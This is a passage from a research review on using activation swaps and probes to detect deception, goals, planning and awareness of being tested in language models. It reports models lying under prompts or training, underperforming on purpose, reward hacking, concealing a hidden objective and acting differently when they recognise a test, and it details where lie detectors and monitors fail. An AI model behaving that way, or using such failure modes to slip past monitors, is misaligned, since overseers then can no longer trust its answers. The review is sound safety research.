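One possible reason is that Amy's ignorance also makes the models more likely to say "no" to any question. If the two effects add up, with *c* for concealment and *n* for the tendency to say "no", then Gemma's results give *c* + *n* = 59 and *c* − *n* = 8, so *c* is about 34 points and *n* about 26. For Qwen they are 13 and 12. On this rough calculation, the general tendency to say "no" accounts for nearly as much of the change as concealment does. A subspace trained only on positive questions could therefore encode that tendency and still look like M. Training and testing on both wordings would distinguish the two, because swapping M should make "yes" more likely for one wording and "no" more likely for the other.

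The evidence for the second half of M, that misleading Amy must serve an objective, is much weaker. Telling Alpha to maximise returns made Gemma's preference for concealment 12 points stronger when concealment protected the gains, but also 3 points stronger when it forfeited them. The figures for Qwen were 9 and 4. If the models were pursuing the stated objective, the instruction should have weakened the preference when concealment forfeited the gains. But the models failed checks of whether they understood the payoffs, so Shkolnikov treats these results as exploratory. A follow-up on what Amy might come to believe was inconclusive.

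**Emergence misattribution** means wrongly concluding that a model devised a deceptive strategy by itself. Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave Alpha an objective and a reason to conceal the tip with prompts that also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic raised the preference for concealment by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The gap was 36 and 29 points when the models reasoned first and Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off before it stated an answer. These results don't show that models can't work out such a tactic, and any tactic they did produce might have come from their training data.

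Shkolnikov argues that none of this establishes that the model has an objective of its own. That matters for agency, but much less for a test of M. A deceptive strategy learned from training data can do as much damage as one the model invented, and M could have the same causal role in both.

These experiments all changed the prompt, and none swapped activations. They show that the preferred answer depends on the sentence about Amy, but they don't show which internal state carries the information. Prompts with the two versions of that sentence would make a good base and source for an interchange intervention to test this. Copying activations from the run in which Amy knows into the run in which she doesn't should reduce the preference for concealment. A pair of prompts that differ in some irrelevant fact about Amy would provide a control.

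### Truth directions and the answers models give

Earlier interventions on lying mostly targeted truth rather than M. In 2023, Kenneth Li and others made models answer more truthfully by steering them along a direction associated with truth. The same year, Campbell, Ren and Guo told a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 either to answer honestly or to lie, then copied activations from honest runs into lying ones. They used probes and these swaps to identify five important layers, and intervening on 46 attention heads in those layers made the lying model answer honestly. But the two prompts gave different instructions, so those heads may encode the instruction to lie rather than anything about misleading a listener.

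In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested whether truth directions still matter when a model plays a role. They applied linear truth probes to models playing figures such as Aristotle. According to their post on the work, the probes scored falsehoods commonly believed in the persona's era as less false than other falsehoods on the same topics. This suggests that a persona changes more than the wording of the answer.

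In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (2026), Ghosh then tested whether a model's answers depend on the change that truth probes detect when it plays a persona. Models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families played a European scholar living in 1500. They judged 41 to 89 per cent of the falsehoods believed at that time to be true, compared with a baseline of 3 to 6 per cent, and their truth probe readings shifted in the same direction. But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13 per cent. Even a probe at the position of the answer, whose readings correlated at 0.82 to 0.94 with the model's answers, accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect.

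Ghosh's results suggest that most of the persona's effect on the report doesn't depend on a change in T, though a researcher who relied on the probes might have concluded that it did. The results don't rule out a role for T, because the model could store it in a second place or in a form that linear probes miss. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less sure of the mechanism. The results also concern role-play, so truth directions could still matter when a model answers without a persona. The truth neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found did affect a model's judgements, but in a task that gave it no reason to lie.

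If a truth probe disagrees with a model's answer, that is only weak evidence that the model is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk about these disagreements, reports no notable cluster of cases in which a model seemed to intend to deceive. The probe and the model's output behaved more like two imperfect ways of predicting the truth, and combining them used the strengths of both.

### Finding a cause and building a detector

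A detector can detect a lie without reading its cause. Interrogators can sometimes catch liars by their stress, although stress isn't what makes the statement false. Smith and colleagues make the same point about a possible "deception" feature in a language model, which could be causally important or a side product. An interchange intervention on a side product would fail, but a probe could still use it to flag deception.

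*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a promising example. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by exploiting a faulty test or copying a remembered solution. Goodfire found it in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts across three capable open models and three benchmarks for AI agents. It compared average activations on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. Probes for this direction generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases missed by monitors that read only the models' written reasoning. They also cost much less to run than a second language model that checks every output.

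To find out what the direction represents, the researchers looked at which internet texts activated it most. One described computers that manufacturers design to be fast only during speed tests. This supports reading the direction as a concept of gaming a metric, but doesn't show that the model cheats because of it. A researcher could test that by swapping the activation along the direction between an honest attempt and a hacking attempt at the same task. The direction can be used to monitor for cheating without knowing whether it causes the cheating, but anyone who plans to suppress it needs to know. If it is only a by-product, removing it could stop the monitor from detecting cheating without reducing the cheating itself.

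A real cause of deception can also be a poor detector of it. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to use separate mechanisms for each case, so a site that carries M in the box game might have no role in the trading scenario, even if every swap in the box game succeeded. They compare the harder possibilities to a chess program that often makes a certain kind of move because its search happens to favour it, without any internal feature for that kind of move.

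A model's self-reports and actions may also have separate causes. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues steered four open models on questionnaires about risk and on tasks that involved taking risks. The internal directions that changed how the models described themselves were largely separate from those that changed how they behaved. A swap that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore leave its risk-taking unchanged.

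### Detectors on models trained to lie

The most thorough recent test of lie detectors comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. They tested four detectors:

- The **Apollo probe**, from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and others, reads activations during the answer itself.
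- The **Did-You-Lie probe**, a new method, asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its yes or no.
- The **unrelated-questions classifier** uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions about other things.
- The **reasoning judge** is a second language model that reads everything the first one wrote, including its reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues used prompts to get 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about facts the models knew. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 model organisms from two versions of Qwen. Some acted on a belief about the user's gender but denied having that belief, some underperformed on maths questions in English, and others had hidden habits such as inventing citations about AI safety.

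The table shows the median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the examples were selected in a way that favoured it. To show that the models were lying, the researchers kept only answers whose written reasoning contained the hidden belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test set contains only lies that some method can detect.

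They did check the beliefs in other ways. For example, a model trained to believe that the user was female used feminine forms when it translated a sentence into French, even though the request didn't mention gender. On new tasks of this kind, the gender models acted on the trained belief 60 per cent of the time in one version of Qwen and 78 per cent in the other. This is better evidence of T than there was for earlier model organisms. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these earlier organisms and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

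Poor thresholds account for part of the drop on trained lies. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to guessing, but it still scored a random lie higher than a random honest answer about 75 per cent of the time, the same rate as the Did-You-Lie probe. The researchers had set the thresholds for both probes and for the unrelated-questions method using ordinary instruction-following data, where few answers resemble a denial of a hidden habit.

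The detectors also failed for different reasons. When a model got its secret about gender from a system prompt rather than from training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so this kind of lie was already difficult for them. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that the model's training weakened the probe. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may be useful as one of several tools in an audit, but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

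These models would need some adaptation for swap tests. A model trained to believe that every user is female has the same value of T in every ordinary run, so no ordinary run can serve as a source for the other value. The model that underperforms only in English is more suitable, because a researcher can pair an English question with its translation. The researcher would still have to design the swap to separate the hidden strategy from the language.

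### What an alarm is worth

Goldowsky-Dill and others reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the published code had set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, which gives an alarm a likelihood ratio of 73.2/1, or about 73.

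Suppose someone starts with 20 per cent confidence that an answer is a lie. An alarm raises this to 95 per cent, and no alarm lowers it to 6 per cent. But these updates rely on the 73.2 per cent figure, which comes from prompted lies. On the trained lies, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that lies were flagged only 4 percentage points more often than honest answers. Many pairs of detection and false-alarm rates fit that figure, and the table shows two of them.

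| Case | Lies caught | False alarms | Belief after an alarm | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted lies | 73.2% | 1% | 95% | 6% |
| Trained lies, if false alarms stay rare | 5% | 1% | 56% | 19% |
| Trained lies, if false alarms are common | 14% | 10% | 26% | 19% |

In both cases involving trained lies, the absence of an alarm barely changes our estimate of how likely the model is to be lying. An alarm could still be informative, depending on the false-alarm rate, which has to be measured on honest answers to the same kind of question.

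For a model that deceives strategically without having been trained to do so as an experiment, we do not know how often it lies, how many of those lies the probe would catch, or how often the probe would flag its honest answers. The 20 per cent starting point is only an illustration. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, an alarm from a probe with the published rates would raise the probability of a lie to just 7 per cent.

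A swap test for M has the same gap. Its likelihood ratio depends on how often the test would pass in a model whose reports depend on misleading someone and in one that only follows orders or plays a part. To estimate either rate, researchers need models they can confidently place in one group or the other.

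## Testing for goals, plans and awareness of being tested

In the box game, M is true only if misleading the listener serves an objective, but a successful swap of M doesn't show what that objective is. A model that lies in order to win the prize could pass the test. So could a model that has only learned to name the wrong box whenever an uninformed rival asks. To test for the objective itself, a researcher needs a variable for the end that the model is pursuing:

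```
G = the end being pursued
S = the situation, as the model represents it
action = the best available means to G in S
```

If G represents the model's goal, copying it from a source run into a base run should make the model pursue the source run's goal through actions that suit the base run. Suppose that in the source run, an agent turns left in a maze to reach some cheese. In the base run, it is walking straight towards an exit in a different maze, with the cheese on its right. If G represents the goal of reaching the cheese, the agent should turn right after the swap. If it turns left instead, G represents an action or a habit of turning left.

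### Moving a question into another story

The clearest result of this kind concerns a very simple goal, answering a particular question. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) gave language models a text and asked them to find something in it. In one example, the source is a story about Alice in London with a question about the city, and the base is a story about Bob in Paris with a question about the main character. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the source into the base, one layer at a time. The table uses this example to show the typical results for Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

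| Layer of the swap | Answer | What the swap carried |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | Nothing that changed the answer |
| 15 to 16 | Paris | The question |
| After 27 | London | The finished answer |

"Paris" answers the source's question using the base's story, and neither run gives that answer without a swap. Variengien and Winsor call this request patching. They tried it on 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and on 15 sets of tasks, including translation, factual recall and reading code. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70 per cent of the time. They counted a swap as working if the predicted answer got at least 70 per cent of the probability the model normally gives to the right answer, after rescaling. At the best layer, the swap worked in 98 of the 106 combinations. Alexandre Variengien reports in a post about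 the work that 56 combinations passed 90 per cent.

The swap also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the copied state doesn't depend on their order. To check whether the swap had triggered an unusual mechanism, the researchers wrote a normal prompt with the base's story and the source's question. In Pythia-2.8b, the later components' behaviour on this prompt differed by less than 12 per cent from their behaviour after the swap. This is good evidence against a dormant pathway, though only for one model and one type of question.

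Another example in Variengien's post separates a request from a habit. The source is the pattern "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:", which continues with K. The base is "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:", which continues with E.

| What the copied state holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | K |
| The habit of repeating what came before | E |
| A request for whatever followed B | 3 |

The model answered 3. But request patching seemed to be absent in large models on abstract patterns like this. Variengien and Winsor suggest this is because the task is so simple and the models so wide.

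They also used the swap to protect models from distracting text in the prompt, such as a sentence that names a false city. Copying the request from one trusted prompt raised the accuracy of a 12-billion-parameter model from 15.5 to 97.5 per cent. But when the distracting text named the correct city, the swap usually couldn't show whether the model had answered the question or followed the distraction. Testing for hidden goals involves this harder problem, because a model with a bad goal may behave well for long periods.

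A request is also very different from a lasting goal. The prompt states it, one lookup satisfies it, and it has no further role once the model has produced the word. All the requests in these experiments asked for a single attribute. A stronger test would block the obvious way to reach the goal and check whether the model finds another way after the swap.

### Choosing between the prompt and prior knowledge

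Some internal settings apply to many questions. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow an instruction either to ignore or to rely on a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is London". They then learned one direction at layer 16 by swapping activations between prompts that differed only in this instruction. The direction was trained so that a swap along it would switch the answer between "Paris" and "London".

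Next, they removed the instruction and set the activation's position along this direction by hand. The table shows how often each version of the model answered correctly at both settings.

| Version of the model | With the instruction | With the direction set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chat version, trained on the task | 95% | 83% |
| Chat version, untrained on the task | 45% | 73% |
| Base version, with ten examples | 25% | 88% |
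| Base version, trained on the task | 83% | 20% |
| Base version, no training or examples | 0% | 0% |

One setting of the direction gives the right city for each question, so the direction carries a policy rather than a fixed answer. It also transferred to versions of the model that were not used to find it, although it worked poorly in the base version trained on the same task. The researchers found similar directions in a Gemma and a Mistral model. With the direction set by hand, the trained chat version scored only 37 per cent on arithmetic, where the model sometimes has to use a false statement as a step in a calculation.

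The researchers chose the hand-set values, 6 and −6, because they worked best on a validation set, so this part of the experiment is steering rather than a swap. The direction also doesn't show why the model uses one source over the other. A model that ignores a document because its user asked it to might have the same value along that direction as one that ignores its operator's instructions to pursue a goal of its own.

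### Planning a route

A plan is a sequence of steps toward a goal, so a researcher can also test for one by changing the steps and checking that the goal stays the same. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network had no built-in planning procedure. Using linear probes on its activations, they could predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it.

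The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probes' direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the first move at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network still solved the level but took the long route. The table compares these interventions with adding random directions of similar size.

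| Layer | Player's route | Random | Box's route | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The edits gave the network only the first step of the long route, and it had to compute the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan the probes read after the edit also follows the new route. This is stronger evidence of planning than the probes alone. However, the results for the random directions varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points.

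These experiments did not change the goal. An earlier study by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, changed which goal a maze-solving network pursued, in some cases by altering a single activation. The network had several goals and pursued different ones depending on the context. The researchers found 11 channels, each a grid of activations covering the maze, that tracked the location of the cheese, so swapping only one might not be enough to change the goal.

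### Planning a rhyme

Much of the evidence about planning in language models comes from rhyming couplets, because the last word of the second line has to fit a sound that came many words earlier. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for a plan. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a certain later word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context in which that word fits (backward planning). The second condition resembles the test for a goal, since it requires the means to suit the end.

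They found both over a distance of one word. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". In Qwen-3 models, some internal features represented "accountant". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. The effect shrank when the researchers held all other features fixed, so part of it passed through intermediate features. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly over 80 per cent of the time, while the smallest models always wrote "a".

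Couplets gave a weaker result. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then reached the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for their ordinary rhymes. The words before the rhyme also changed, but the changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. With the steering still on, the model was about as likely to reach it after the original second line as after the altered one. So these models plan the rhyme forward, but show little sign of planning backward from it to choose words that lead up to it.

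Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used swaps to find where models store the rhyme of a couplet. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. But replacing that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those models apparently kept reading the sound from the last word of the first line, where swaps worked well. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap at the line break produced the other couplet's rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78.

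Ma and Rui traced Gemma's result to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Swapping the three heads with the most attention had almost no effect, while swapping all five produced the new rhyme 46 per cent of the time. The swap shows that a later rhyme depends on information at the line break, but not that the model has chosen a word or builds the line towards one.

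### Tracking what a character believes

A model that deceives someone strategically needs a representation of what that person knows. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) looked for such representations using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model then has to say what one character believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 examples that it answered correctly.

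The causal model gives each character, object and drink a marker for whether it came first or second in the story. To answer, it uses the character's and object's markers to find the marker for the right drink, then uses that marker to look up the word. In one example, the base's first drink is beer and its second is coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". In the source, the right answer is the first drink, "tea".

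If the copied state holds the marker, the model should look up the first drink in the base's own story and answer "beer". Swaps at the last token in layers 34 to 52 consistently gave this answer, which neither run gives without a swap. After layer 56 the swaps gave "tea", because the model had already looked up the word by then.

The researchers also varied whether one character could see the other's actions. In layers 10 to 23, copying the state of the sentence about visibility from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. In layers 24 to 31, copying the state of either that sentence or the question alone failed, but copying both worked. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the two places holding matching halves of a reference, so changing only one breaks the match.

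These results show that a model can track who knows what and use that information to answer a question, but not that it uses the same variable when it chooses what to tell someone. A researcher could test this by learning the subspace for visibility on these stories, then swapping activations in that subspace in the box game without relearning it.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Researchers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, but the model may not write this down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for unwritten signs in Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model.

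A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, and the texts often contain false details. In one safety test, Claude learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude declined to blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but one of the autoencoder's texts read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

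For each conversation, the researchers took 50 random tokens from Claude's responses and counted the conversation as test-aware if the text for any of them referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of conversations met this standard, and in seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, gives rates of 26 per cent for the SWE-bench Verified coding problems and under 1 per cent for real conversations on Claude.ai.

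The rule of counting any one of 50 texts makes these percentages hard to interpret. If each text independently had a 0.6 per cent chance of mentioning an evaluation, then

$$1 - 0.994^{50} = 26\%$$

of conversations would count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise warn that a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean Claude believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time. They recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

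Nobody can observe directly whether Claude takes a situation to be a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as it should:

- It was generally higher on evaluations than in real use. Among 50 conversations from internal coding work, it flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.
- Steering Claude's activations towards a prompt that said it was being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering the other way lowered it.
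- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The checks make it unlikely that the texts are unrelated to Claude's activations. They are less useful for distinguishing a belief about the current situation from the topic of testing. The two coding conversations raised a flag because of their topic, and a steering vector made from a statement about testing could add the topic without the belief.

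The checks also measure what the texts contain, not whether Claude's behavior depends on it. Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing this. Claude was asked for an odd number, but the prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the text for one token so that even numbers were penalized, converted the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't name an answer, so it probably changed something earlier in the computation than the choice of number.

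A swap test could apply the same idea to awareness of being tested. It would need a task on which the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in a realistic coding task but reports the problem honestly when the task looks like a test. The base is the realistic coding task, and the source is a chemistry exam that looks like a test.

| What the copied state holds | Behaviour in the coding task |
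|---|---|
| Awareness of being tested | Reports the problem |
| The exam's answer or format | Gives a letter or discusses chemistry |
| A sign of testing that the model doesn't use | Takes the shortcut |

The rewritten evaluations already provide a control, since a realistic version of the same chemistry question should have no such effect. The reverse swap, copying the state from a realistic task into a test, matters more for safety. If this makes the model take the shortcut, its good behaviour there depended on recognising the test. If the model behaves the same way in both settings, this experiment can't provide evidence about awareness, because the causal model predicts no change.

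### Goals in long-running agents

Language models now often work as agents that take many actions in a row. Most of the swaps described so far are scored on one word or one line, whereas an agent's goal may show only in the pattern of a long response. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, scored whole responses. They swapped one attention head at a time between paired prompts, such as requests for verse and for prose, and measured

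$$\log p'(r_s) - \log p'(r_b)$$

where *p′* is the probability after the swap, and *r* with the subscripts *s* and *b* stands for the responses to the source and the base. Steering the heads with the highest scores often worked better than steering heads chosen with probes, but not always. On refusals in Qwen-14B, one steering method succeeded 46 per cent of the time with these heads and 20 per cent with the probes' choice. For verse in the same model, another method did better with the probes' choice, at 45 per cent against 20.

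This measure suits prompts that differ in only one respect, because the source's response then also fits the base prompt. When a goal is moved into a different situation, the right response is new, and scoring the model on matching the source's words would favour a site that holds a fixed answer rather than the goal. The researcher would instead have to write the predicted response or have a judge assess the model's response.

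An agent may also keep its goal in written notes that it rereads at every step. Swapping an activation once could then fail because the next reading restores the old goal. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits to the short route at every step of the game. Editing the note is simpler and shows whether the agent follows it, but the agent may also hold the goal in its activations. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) describes a way to compare the two for written reasoning. The method replaces activations at the reasoning tokens and, as a control, at an equal number of random tokens elsewhere in the prompt. If the notes and the rest of the prompt hold matching parts of a goal, as in the visibility experiment, the researcher may have to swap both.

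An agent's mistakes can also make its goal hard to identify. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can fail to reach its goal while acting sensibly on a wrong picture of its surroundings. The study used probes to read a map of a grid world from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, then compared the agent's moves with that map instead of the real one. A swap test for G also requires knowing how the model represents its situation, because the predicted action depends on that representation.

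A goal that a model has in every context is the hardest to test, because no ordinary run lacks the goal and could serve as the source. A trained belief that every user is female poses the same problem. If a goal appears only in some contexts, researchers can compare runs with and without it, but only if they know which contexts to compare.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden objective. Its training included documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. Automated auditors using a natural language autoencoder could trace the behaviour to its cause without seeing the training data. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the altered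 model, so some of what it wrote about the biases may have come from its own weights rather than the activation it was describing.

The five remaining biases can help distinguish a goal from a set of habits, because a model that pursues high scores would be expected to exploit them even if it was only trained on the other 47. A researcher could learn a subspace on the 47 by swapping activations between the altered model and the original, then test whether swapping the same subspace makes the original model exploit the five. A failure would be hard to interpret because the two models may not use the same directions for the same variables.
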